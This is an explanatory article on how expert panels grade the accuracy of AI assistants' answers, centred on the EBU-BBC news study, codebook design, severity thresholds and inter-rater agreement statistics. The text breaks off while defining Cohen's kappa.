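# Rater agreement and codebook design when experts grade AI accuracy

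## How a panel of experts grades AI answers

Expert grading measures how often an AI system gets things wrong. People who know a subject read the system's answers and label each one, for example as "accurate" or "significantly wrong". Researchers then calculate the error rate, which is the share of answers with a bad label. They use this method when no answer key exists, or when an answer runs to several paragraphs and can be wrong in ways that no key could cover.

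A rater is a person who labels answers. Raters follow a codebook, a set of written rules for what to label, which labels are available and how to choose between them. A unit is the piece of text that receives one label, which can be a whole answer, a sentence, a single claim or a marked span.

One of the largest studies in which experts graded AI answers was about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded four AI assistants' answers to questions about current affairs: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. The best-known result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Most of what can go right or wrong with expert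 grading happens in the steps between asking the questions and calculating a figure like that.

### From a question to an answer

The project team took a longlist of top search questions from BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published material that an assistant could draw on. They included who the Pope is, how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs, how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake and why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits. The team did not choose questions for their difficulty or try to trick the assistants. If anything, the set was a little easy, because coordinating so many organisations meant fixing the questions well in advance. Fewer of them therefore concerned stories that were still developing when the assistants were tested, which assistants tend to handle badly.

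Eighteen broadcasters translated these "core" questions into their own languages and four asked them in English. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of answers. With 30 questions and four assistants, each set had 120 possible answers, for a total of 2,760. Some broadcasters also added "custom" questions on local stories, which the EBU used for examples and mostly kept out of the statistics.

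The broadcasters asked each question in a fresh chat, preceded by a short instruction. NPR, the American public radio network, for instance, told the assistants to use NPR sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks while they collected answers. Both steps were meant to show how assistants treat a broadcaster's journalism when they use it. The instruction may also have affected the answers. Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster named in the prompt ("according to RTVE and other sources") without linking to anything that broadcaster had published. Evaluators found such unverifiable or incorrect sourcing claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction only in its wording. Users who ask the same questions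 without the instruction might see fewer such claims.

In one example of the process, Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish on 28 May 2025 who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died on 21 April. One of the two sources it linked to was the Wikipedia article about Yle. Yle's staff saved the text and the links, and the answer went to a journalist for grading.

### What the journalists had to decide

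The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions, about ten each on average, plus 353 answers to custom questions. The 51 missing core answers went ungraded because an assistant refused to answer, a broadcaster failed to generate the answer, or a journalist was ill or unavailable. The project hid from the raters which assistant had written each answer. Hiding this guards against favouritism toward one product, but it can't do much about an interest that all the raters shared, since they worked for news organisations and were judging, among other things, how assistants treated those organisations' work.

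In this study, journalists rated each answer as a whole, giving a separate rating for every question that applied to it. The questions covered five criteria. Two questions dealt with accuracy, one on the facts in general and one on direct quotes. For each question, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". Journalists rarely chose "don't know", doing so for only 41 of the 2,709 answers on general accuracy.

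Raters graded each answer as a whole, so one bad sentence could bring down the grade of an answer with twenty good ones. Longer answers also give raters more places to find a fault, while shorter ones risk leaving something out. Broadcasters often described Copilot's answers as the shortest, and Copilot had the highest share of significant issues with context, at 23%, compared with roughly 10% for each of the others. It also quoted people least often.

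The headline result depends on how raters distinguish "some issues" from "significant issues". For every question, the EBU classed a problem as significant if it would have a material or significant impact on that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, "some issues" meant "minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader", while "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that "could materially mislead the reader". A rater who finds a wrong date must therefore also imagine a reader and judge whether the error could materially mislead them.

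To help the journalists make this decision, a coordinator in each newsroom briefed them, and the central team supplied written and video material, definitions of the questions and ratings, and, for every question, an example of an issue that counted as "some" and one that counted as "significant". Research specialists had reviewed the wording beforehand. Raters had to judge each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant produced it, so that later developments would not count against the assistant. They also described in free text each issue they rated as significant. Project teams then checked the significant ratings, which affects how individual labels become a published rate.

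A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors that the journalists found. It lists eight kinds of accuracy error, including fabricated facts, out-of-date information, muddled chronology and false causal links. It defines an accurate answer as one that gets the facts right and is faithful to any source it cites. These two requirements usually agree, but they conflict when the source is wrong or out of date. The Toolkit was written from the results as a guide for AI developers, newsrooms and the public, and it is not the codebook that the raters used.

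Accuracy here means that an answer matches the facts. An inaccurate answer can still be honest if it matches what the model takes to be true. If ChatGPT named Francis because it had no information about his death, its answer was inaccurate but not dishonest.

### From labels to a headline

An answer counted towards the 45% if it had at least one significant issue on any criterion. The Pope answer had two possible ones, the out-of-date claim and the irrelevant link, and either would have been enough. When the EBU included answers that had only "some issues", the share with any problem rose to 81%.

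| Criterion | What the journalist judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the sources given support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotes match their source | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and perspective to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% |
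| Editorialising | Whether the answer adds opinions that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% (of 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's content) |
| Any of these | | 45% |

Sourcing problems accounted for most of the significant issues, and Gemini accounted for most of the sourcing problems. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Counting significant issues of any kind, Gemini's rate was 76%, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Their combined rate was about 34%, so including Gemini raised the headline figure by about ten points. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

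The sourcing figure also partly reflects a rule that anyone could apply without expert judgement. The EBU counted an answer as having a significant sourcing issue if it had no link to a specific piece of content, as was the case for some 42% of Gemini's answers. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because links let readers check claims. But a completely accurate answer with no link would still count among the 45%.

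This makes it hard to defend the full title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), which goes on to say that this happens 45% of the time. An answer misrepresents news content when it gets wrong what a news organisation reported. A missing link doesn't do that, and neither does a lack of context in an answer that draws on other material. The full report gives a figure much closer to the claim. Among answers that referred to the participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% introduced significant inaccuracies into that content, including inaccurate quotes. That is still a serious finding, but the rate is a third of the one in the title.

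The choice of questions also affected the result. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar and 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. With more questions like the World Cup one, the same journalists would have found a lower overall rate for the same assistants. The 45% is an average over these 30 questions, so it doesn't give the chance that any particular news answer is bad.

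The share of answers rated as having significant issues depends on where raters draw the line between "some" and "significant." The EBU published raw counts for each assistant. Added together, they show that journalists checking general accuracy, excluding direct quotes, found no issues in 1,364 answers, some issues in 840 and significant issues in 464. If slightly stricter raters had moved one in ten of those 840 answers up a category, the significant share would have risen from 17% to 20% for the same answers. Slightly more lenient raters would have lowered it.

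All of these figures describe the free versions of the assistants, on their default settings, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The rates don't directly measure today's assistants, and later evidence suggests that the products developed quickly. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer or different systems on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each drawn from that day's BBC reporting in one of six languages. Four of the six got more than 90% right, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%. Without the answer options, scores fell by 11 to 13% for the best systems. The difference between 95.6% and the earlier 45% doesn't measure progress, because picking the right option out of five is a much narrower task than writing an answer in which a journalist can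 find no fault with the sourcing, context or tone. In July 2026, more than a year after the assistants wrote the answers, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% in its coverage of an EBU event in Geneva.

### Would a second panel give the same labels?

Grading texts by written rules is much older than AI. Social scientists call it content analysis, and it began in the late nineteenth century, when researchers measured how many columns newspapers gave to each subject. In 1910 the sociologist Max Weber called for a systematic study of the press. The political scientist Harold Lasswell applied the approach to propaganda in the 1920s, and in 1952 Bernard Berelson defined it as the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication", a definition that people still repeat.

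To call a result "objective", we need evidence that it doesn't depend on who did the labeling. When one person reads a thousand articles and concludes that a newspaper is hostile to immigrants, nobody else can tell how much of that impression comes from the newspaper and how much from the reader. A second team provides the evidence if it arrives at the same labels using only the codebook and the same articles. Content analysts therefore test a codebook before the main work begins. They have at least two people label the same material independently and publish a measure of how well those people agreed. The same reasoning applies to AI answers. The finding that "45% of answers had a significant issue" partly reflects the judgment of the 271 people on this panel, unless another panel of competent journalists would have produced roughly the same number.

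Whether an answer contains a link is manifest in Berelson's sense, so two raters will hardly ever disagree about it. But raters have to use their judgement to decide whether an inaccuracy could materially mislead a reader, because the text alone doesn't show that.

Reliability is the degree to which other raters using the same codebook would give the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture what they are meant to capture, such as whether a claim is true. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, the EBU's Toolkit describes an answer in which Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot cited a 2023 CBC article and represented it accurately, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO had 32 members. If two raters had checked the answer only against that article and both chosen "no issues", they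 would have agreed perfectly and both been wrong. Adding ten more raters who checked the same article would only have made the wrong label seem better supported.

Agreement between raters does not prove that their labels are right. But if a codebook allows only one correct label for an answer and two raters choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can't know how often this happens in their study unless they compare two raters.

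Neither the full report of the EBU-BBC study nor the Toolkit contains an agreement coefficient, a statistic that compares how often raters agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance. Each newsroom generated its own answers, with its own name in the prompt, and then graded them. The methodology describes no set of answers that two newsrooms graded independently. The EBU does not state how many journalists rated each answer. Some answers may have had a second reader from the start, but an outsider can't work out from the published material how often two readers agreed. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in one set to 67% in another, and the study had no common set of answers for checking whether the difference came from the assistants or the raters.

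The workload is probably a large part of the explanation. Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to grade, and having two newsrooms grade everything would have doubled that work. Translating answers for a newsroom in another country also creates problems. But two newsrooms that share a language could have graded the same few dozen answers to give a first estimate of agreement. The study had three German-speaking broadcasters and four that worked in English.

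*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project on AI and the news, gives an example of such a check. Specialists labelled, among other things, the sources that AI systems cite. For the final test, at least two experts labelled the material independently, and a more senior expert settled disagreements. *NewsBench* reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.83 when experts sorted sources into six types, such as "scholarly" or "journalistic". It was 0.69, with an uncertainty range of 0.52 to 0.83, when they decided whether a state controlled the outlet. Neither figure applies to the EBU-BBC study, because sorting a source into a type is surely easier than deciding whether an error could materially mislead someone, and agreement on the harder task might be a good deal lower.

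Wilde and colleagues also measured agreement before and after they revised their guidelines. On one set of sources, alpha for source type rose from 0.74 under the first version to 0.82 under the revised one. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the written rules rather than from longer practice with the same examples, because the 0.83 came from new material and from experts who had not helped develop the guidelines.

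## Writing a codebook for accuracy and significant error

Before grading begins, a codebook for accuracy must specify what text each label applies to, what evidence raters may use, what date to judge the facts by, which labels exist, and how bad an error must be to count as significant. It also needs rules for hard cases such as opinions, omissions and claims that nobody can check. Any of these choices can change the published error rate for the same answers.

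The EBU describes an answer in which Gemini told the BBC that a change in the law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law would actually ban their sale and supply. Two careful journalists could agree on these facts and still choose different labels. One might reason that the reader has correctly learned that shops will stop selling vapes, while the other might reason that the reader now wrongly thinks customers will be breaking the law.

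### The unit

Rating each answer as a whole, as the EBU's journalists did, works if raters follow the rule that one significant error makes the whole answer significantly inaccurate. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow such a rule when they grade summaries. They used four collections in which each summary had one human label, faithful or unfaithful to its source document. By definition, a single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful.

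Zhang and colleagues had five language models label every sentence of a summary separately, and then combined the labels either by taking the lowest (the strict rule) or by averaging them. If one sentence out of three is wrong, the strict rule gives 0 and the summary fails, while the average is 0.67, which looks mostly fine. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models in two of the four collections, and for three of the five models in the other two. In the largest collection, with 20,000 summaries, the largest model's correlation with the human labels was 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the strict rule.

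False alarms from the models could also have weakened that correlation, even if the human raters had been perfectly strict, because a single one is enough to fail a summary under the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues had 492 sentences labelled by hand and found that the models made too few mistakes for this to explain the result. Their direct check is easier to interpret. An annotator compared disputed sentences with the source in summaries that people had passed although all five models had flagged at least one sentence. The annotator confirmed 61 of 78 as unsupported, though some of these were stray website text. All the correlations are modest, so this is a tendency that not every grader will share. But it suggests that a journalist who finds one serious error among twenty sound sentences may settle for "some issues", and that whole-answer labels then undercount significant errors.

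Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, compared grading whole answers with grading single sentences. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had asked on a clinical platform, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians graded the 300 answers, three physicians per answer, for correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. Under the coarse codebook, they rated the whole answer. Under the fine codebook, they saw the answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The table gives their agreement coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement.

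| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Single sentences (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A rater can usually check a sentence such as "isotretinoin is not an antibiotic" without the rest of the answer. Relevance depends on the question and on what the other sentences already cover, so it makes sense that isolating a sentence hurts agreement on relevance. The 0.90 slightly overstates agreement on accuracy because nearly everything was correct at the sentence level, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, and raters who rarely see an error have few chances to disagree about one.

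The choice of unit also changed the correctness scores. The physicians' own answers scored 0.78 when graders read them whole and 0.99 when they read them sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders reading whole answers mistook elaboration for correctness.

Sentence-level grading took 460 seconds per answer, against 239 for whole answers. Grading three sentences per answer instead of six removed most of the difference and gave similar ratings. Sampling sentences this way is fine for estimating the share of sentences that are wrong, but not for a headline figure that counts answers with at least one error. If an answer has eight sentences and one is wrong, a random sample of three will include the wrong one only three times in eight.

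In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a still smaller unit, the single claim. They collected 170 language-model answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A language model split each answer into about 11 claims with one proposition each, replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing context. Three professional annotators labelled every claim, which took nine minutes of work and cost $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 per answer. At that cost per answer, grading the EBU's 2,709 core answers would have cost about $230,000.

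Raters who grade small units can also miss errors in how sentences relate to each other. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot combined the salute and Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump in a way that implied one had caused the other. A rater who checks each claim separately could mark them all accurate. It is probably best to have raters label sentences or claims for factual accuracy and then answer one question about the impression the whole answer leaves.

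Whatever unit they grade, raters need a rule for counting errors when a text contains several. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages, two mistranslated words count as two errors, but when several errors fall in the same stretch of text, annotators record only the most severe. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark the smallest piece of text whose correction would make the whole claim true.

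### Evidence and date

Raters who search the web freely will read different pages and will sometimes disagree for that reason. Niwa and colleagues avoided this by choosing the evidence in advance. They listed 1,397 web domains that an outside institution had vetted, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. For each claim, all three annotators saw the same set of up to ten pages and recorded the passage that decided the label. The list left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might already contain a verdict.

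Under this restriction, 559 of the 1,913 claims (29%) were finally labelled as not settled by the evidence, although all but two claims had at least one page to read. A journalist with time to make phone calls might have settled some of these. As a check, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage behind the original label, so the check doesn't show whether they would have found it themselves. For news answers, a reasonable compromise would be to give raters a fixed set of sources for each question and let them look further as long as they save the link.

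A codebook also has to cover conflicts between a cited source and the facts, as with the outdated article on NATO's membership. The simplest solution is to give each claim two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether the source supports it. The EBU's questionnaire came close to this, with one question on factual accuracy and another on sourcing.

The EBU judged answers against the facts as they stood when the assistant answered. Niwa and colleagues used the facts as of the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim itself specified a time. The choice matters because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. Their rule suits a test of fact-checking systems, which can receive the date along with the claim, but it would be unfair to an assistant that had answered months earlier. A single day may be too coarse for a death toll or a vote count, so a codebook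 could accept any figure that an official body had published in the two days before the answer.

### The severity threshold

The EBU's journalists rated almost two-thirds of the answers with general accuracy problems as having only "some issues", just below the threshold for a significant error. If the codebook had counted every inaccuracy as significant, the rate of significant errors would have been 48% instead of 17%.

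The line also affects which assistant looks best, as the EBU's counts for each product show.

| Assistant | Significant accuracy issues | Some or significant accuracy issues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracy but the second-highest rate of inaccuracy of any kind. The gaps are small, and some may be due to chance, but someone writing a press release could truthfully have called Gemini either the most accurate of the four or one of the two least accurate.

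The EBU distinguished inaccuracies that "would not" materially mislead the reader from those that "could", which left some cases to raters' judgment. An error that might mislead a few readers but not most fits both definitions. The wording also doesn't specify who the reader is. ChatGPT told the BBC that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man's exoneration, but they had reopened it while the appeal was still under way. Most people who asked about the case would hardly notice the difference, but the BBC's journalist called the error "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

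Translation researchers have been trying for more than a decade to define the line between minor and significant errors. The most detailed of their widely used schemes, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of EU research projects from 2012 to 2018. Raters mark each error in a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Severity is usually minor or major, and many versions add critical. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted MQM in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study with professional translators as raters. They defined major errors as actual translation or grammatical errors and minor errors as smaller imperfections, and they added a neutral level for purely subjective objections. They dropped "critical" because its meaning often depends on context and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective.

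The team's scoring normally deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. The weight therefore doesn't mean that a major error does a reader five times as much harm as a minor one.

Other versions describe the effect on the reader. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) defines a major error for raters as "Seriously changed meaning, difficult to read, decreases usability". The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contests, has guidelines with four severity levels. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which presents an automated grader, summarises them. At level 2 the message stays mostly clear, while at level 3 the distortion misleads the reader. Levels 3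 and 4 count as major, a threshold very close to the EBU's. The automated grader records the level first and applies the threshold afterwards, which would be good practice for human raters too.

A finer severity scale lets analysts see how much the rate of major errors depends on the threshold for "major". Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, considered the split into major and minor too coarse, and had 13 professional linguists grade English-Russian translations on a five-point severity scale. With levels 4 and 5 counted as major, the linguists found 1.74 major errors per passage. Counting level 3 as well would give 2.99, and counting only level 5 would give 0.75, a fourfold difference from the same marks.

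By contrast, Bologna and colleagues used a finer scale and merged its five levels into three because the extra levels added variability without adding value. The two findings are compatible, since raters may well scatter between neighbouring levels. But analysts can merge levels after grading and can't split them, so it is safer to record more levels than the headline result needs.

### How well translation raters agree on severity

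Even professional translators with written definitions agree poorly about severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of MQM labels on the same texts in two language pairs. Their agreement score runs from 0, when two raters have no marks in common, to 1, when all their marks match. The score was 0.51 when any overlap between two marks counted as a match. It was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and 0.10 for passages that raters considered free of errors. The passages were long, so almost every rater found something to mark, but they marked different things.

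*Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) already described MQM as "notorious" for low agreement, and its own raters reached a kappa of about 0.5. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives kappas of only 0.21 and 0.23 for labels from two earlier WMT contests.

Judging a translation is different from checking facts, so these figures don't apply directly to AI answers, but the pattern may. The EBU's figure of 81% for answers with any problem depends on the boundary between a small fault and no fault, where the translators agreed least. Its 45% figure depends on the boundary between small and serious faults, where raters may agree somewhat more.

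Raters also differ in how strict they are overall, as *NewsBench* found with its experts. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six translators per language pair graded roughly equal amounts of text from the same systems. The strictest gave 45% more error points than the most lenient for English-German and 79% more for Chinese-English. The translators graded partly different documents, which may explain some of the gap.

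Much of the disagreement, however, comes from one rater missing an error, which a severity definition cannot prevent. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to revise finished sets of marks. Translators revising their own marks kept more than 80% of them and added 30% more for Chinese-English and 41% more for English-German. Agreement between separate raters then rose a little, from 0.31 to 0.36 in one comparison and from 0.32 to 0.39 in another.

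The time raters spend probably affects how many errors they find. Popov and colleagues repeated a WMT grading protocol with a different group of raters, who spent a median of almost two and a half minutes per passage, compared with 34 seconds in the contest. The new group found five times as many errors and more than seven times as many major ones. These raters also had verified English skills and additional examples, so time wasn't the only difference, and some of the extra errors they marked may not be real. Still, if a codebook defines "significant" carefully but doesn't state how thoroughly to check, much of the error rate will depend on how thorough each rater chooses to be.

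### Severity and importance

To decide whether an inaccuracy could materially mislead someone, a rater must judge both whether a claim is false and how much it matters. Niwa and colleagues had annotators judge these separately, giving each claim one label for factuality and another for its importance to the question. A claim was "main" if it could stand alone as a full or partial answer, "sub" if it added related information and "irrelevant" if it did neither. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that there is normally a fee is main and false, while a claim about hospital charges would be sub.

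Of the 250 false claims, 70 were main, 172 were sub and 8 were irrelevant, so an error rate that treats all claims alike consists mostly of errors in supporting detail. If each claim is labeled for both accuracy and importance, readers can calculate the error rate for all claims or only for the main ones. Without the importance label, a score can miss errors in key information. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) altered model answers to 6,733 queries so that key information was missing or false, and found that existing automatic factuality scores were insensitive to the change.

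Raters need to consider how severe an error is as well as how much it matters to the question. If someone asks what a medicine is for, the dose is a side issue, but a wrong dose could hurt them. A definition of significant error needs to cover both errors in the answer to the question and errors elsewhere in the response that could cause harm if the reader acts on them.

### Omissions, opinions and claims that nobody can settle

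An omission leaves no text in the answer to label. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark the missing words in the original text, but an answer to a question about the news has no original. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues had the same difficulty when they rated risks. They had to work out what an answer should have mentioned, and they agreed poorly with one another under either codebook. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to automatic scoring, comparing answers with a list of reference facts at different levels of importance. Before anyone reads the answers, a grading team could write down two or three facts that any adequate answer must contain. Raters would then only have to check whether each fact is there.

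Opinions need their own label because it makes little sense to call them accurate or inaccurate. Niwa and colleagues marked 9% of claims as impossible to evaluate. These included recommendations, statements about hypothetical events and vague comparisons, such as the claim that Japan's government spends a large amount on scholarships. If such a claim gives a figure, annotators check it like any other fact. When an answer attributes an opinion to someone, annotators can also check whether that person expressed it. For example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but Radio-Canada found that he had called it "a very stupid thing to do".

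The evidence doesn't settle some factual claims, such as the exact minute of a baseball player's birth. Negative claims are harder still, because a web page is unlikely to confirm that a weather agency has *not* announced something. Niwa and colleagues had annotators label such a claim as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event, and add a comment. The lack of a mention on ten pages is weak evidence, but without a rule like this, nearly every negative claim would remain unsettled. The comments let analysts remove these cases later.

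The EBU's "don't know" could mean that the evidence was inconclusive or that the journalist felt unable to judge. A codebook should have separate labels for these, because no rater may be able to settle a claim when the evidence is inconclusive, while a rater who can't judge should pass the answer to a colleague. The team should also decide in advance whether unsettled answers or claims count in the denominator. Leaving out the EBU's 41 "don't know" answers barely changes its accuracy figure, but for Niwa and colleagues, the 250 false claims make up 13% of all claims and 21% of those that the evidence settled.

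### Piloting the codebook

Most of these problems appear only when raters try to apply the rules. In a pilot, a small team normally writes a first version of the codebook, and at least two raters then use it to label the same units independently. The team studies where the raters differed and revises the text, and the raters test the new version on units that nobody has discussed.

Pilots often change more than the codebook's wording. After their pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a category for passages too garbled for raters to pick out individual errors. Niwa and colleagues piloted their procedure on 219 answers and extended their list of approved sources after finding that annotators needed others. Bologna and colleagues used two pilots partly to choose their raters, asking candidates to explain any large disagreement with the others.

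Raters should work independently because people tend to accept marks that are already there. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks on words that no earlier rater had marked as wrong. The translators who revised the marked texts left 13% of the false marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator left 79%. Raters who see a colleague's labels first will therefore appear to agree more than they do.

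When raters disagree, the team should ask each one to explain their grade. If one rater missed the error, the remedy may be more time or a checklist. If the raters relied on different sources, the evidence rule needs revision. The severity definition needs another sentence or example only if both raters saw the same error and weighed it differently. A random sample may contain too few of these cases. At the EBU's accuracy rates, about nine of 50 random answers would have significant issues, so a pilot should add some answers that look doubtful.

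The final test needs new units because the team revised the rules with the old units in mind, and the raters remember how they graded them. After that test, the codebook should stay fixed. If it does change, the team should regrade whatever it labelled under the earlier version. Training matters most when each rater grades few answers. The EBU's journalists graded about ten core answers each, which gave them little time to settle into a common standard. Grading a few practice answers with agreed labels would have taken a noticeable share of their effort, but it would probably have been worthwhile.

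### A worked entry

The following example entry for "significant inaccuracy" draws on the cases above. It uses "would probably" to close the gap between "would not" and "could".

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A false claim, or a false impression that several sentences create together. It would probably give a reader who knows only this answer a wrong reply to the question, lead them to do something risky or costly, or make them think worse of a named person or organisation without good reason. |
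| Evidence and date | The source pack for the question, plus any official or news page that the rater saves. Facts count as of the day of the answer. |
| Include | A wrong reply to the question, even if another sentence contradicts it. A warning, law or deadline that the answer wrongly presents as over. |
| Exclude | Reasonable rounding (accurate). Slips that change neither the reply nor what the reader would do (minor inaccuracy). Opinions, unsettled claims and missing links (separate labels). |
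| Borderline, significant | "It will be illegal to buy vapes", if the reader asked what a ban on selling them means for customers. |
| Borderline, minor | A politician "lacks experience" where the source has "lacks preparation", if the question was about somebody else. |

The last example comes from ChatGPT's description of Jordan Bardella in an answer about his colleague Marine Le Pen. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called the difference "a very relevant nuance", so its journalists might object to the label, but they could still apply it consistently.

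Suppose someone asks on 10 March whether the tap water in the invented town of Brackwater is safe to drink. On 3 March the water company told the whole town, about 11,800 homes, to boil its water. On 9 March it lifted the notice only north of the river. It has not published any test results. An assistant answers in five sentences, which a rater labels as follows.

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Reason |
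|---|---|---|
| "On 4 March the water company told residents to boil their tap water." | Minor inaccuracy | The date is a day late, but this doesn't affect whether the water is safe now. |
| "It lifted the notice on 9 March, so the water is safe again." | Significant inaccuracy | The notice still applies south of the river, where a reader might now drink the water. |
| "The notice covered about 12,000 homes." | Accurate | The figure is a reasonable rounding. |
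| "The company reacted far too slowly." | Opinion | The answer gives no standard for "too slowly". |
| "Bacteria from a farm caused the problem." | Unsettled | Nobody has published the cause. |

The answer also doesn't mention that the south of the town must keep boiling its water, but the rater counts this only once because it is the same error as in the second sentence. One sentence in five is significantly inaccurate, or one in three if the team counts only the sentences that the evidence confirmed or contradicted. The answer as a whole counts as significantly inaccurate, though a rater judging by general impression might have chosen "some issues".

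Raters could still disagree about the first sentence, because someone who drank the water on 3 March and fell ill would care a great deal about the date. If this disagreement came up in a pilot, the team would have to decide whether the definition covers only people who want to know about the water today, and add the case to the borderline examples.

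## Measuring agreement between raters

After two raters label the same answers independently, a team can count how often they chose the same label. Suppose the raters check 100 answers and flag those with a significant error. Both flag the same 12 answers, each flags 8 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 72.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
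| Rater 1 passes | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on 12 + 72 = 84 of the 100 answers, so their percent agreement is 84%. Most of that agreement is on answers that neither rater flagged. Two people who each flagged 20 answers at random would agree on about 68, because they would both flag about 4 and both pass about 64. Percent agreement can therefore be high even when the labels carry no information, and agreement by chance increases as errors become rarer.

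Agreement coefficients correct for this. Most of them have the same form:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. The result is negative if the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in *A*ₑ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that nobody can observe *A*ₑ separately. Each coefficient derives it from a different model of how raters would have labelled without any real agreement.

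### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

William Scott introduced pi in 1955. He imagined two interchangeable raters who flag answers at the same rate, regardless of what the answers contain. If *p* is the share of flags among all the labels from both raters, then

$$A_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the example, 40 of the 200 labels are flags, so *p* is 0.20 and *A*ₑ is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Pi is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means the raters achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

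Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, lets each rater have a separate rate. If Rater 1 flags a share *p*₁ of the answers and Rater 2 a share *p*₂, then

$$A_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

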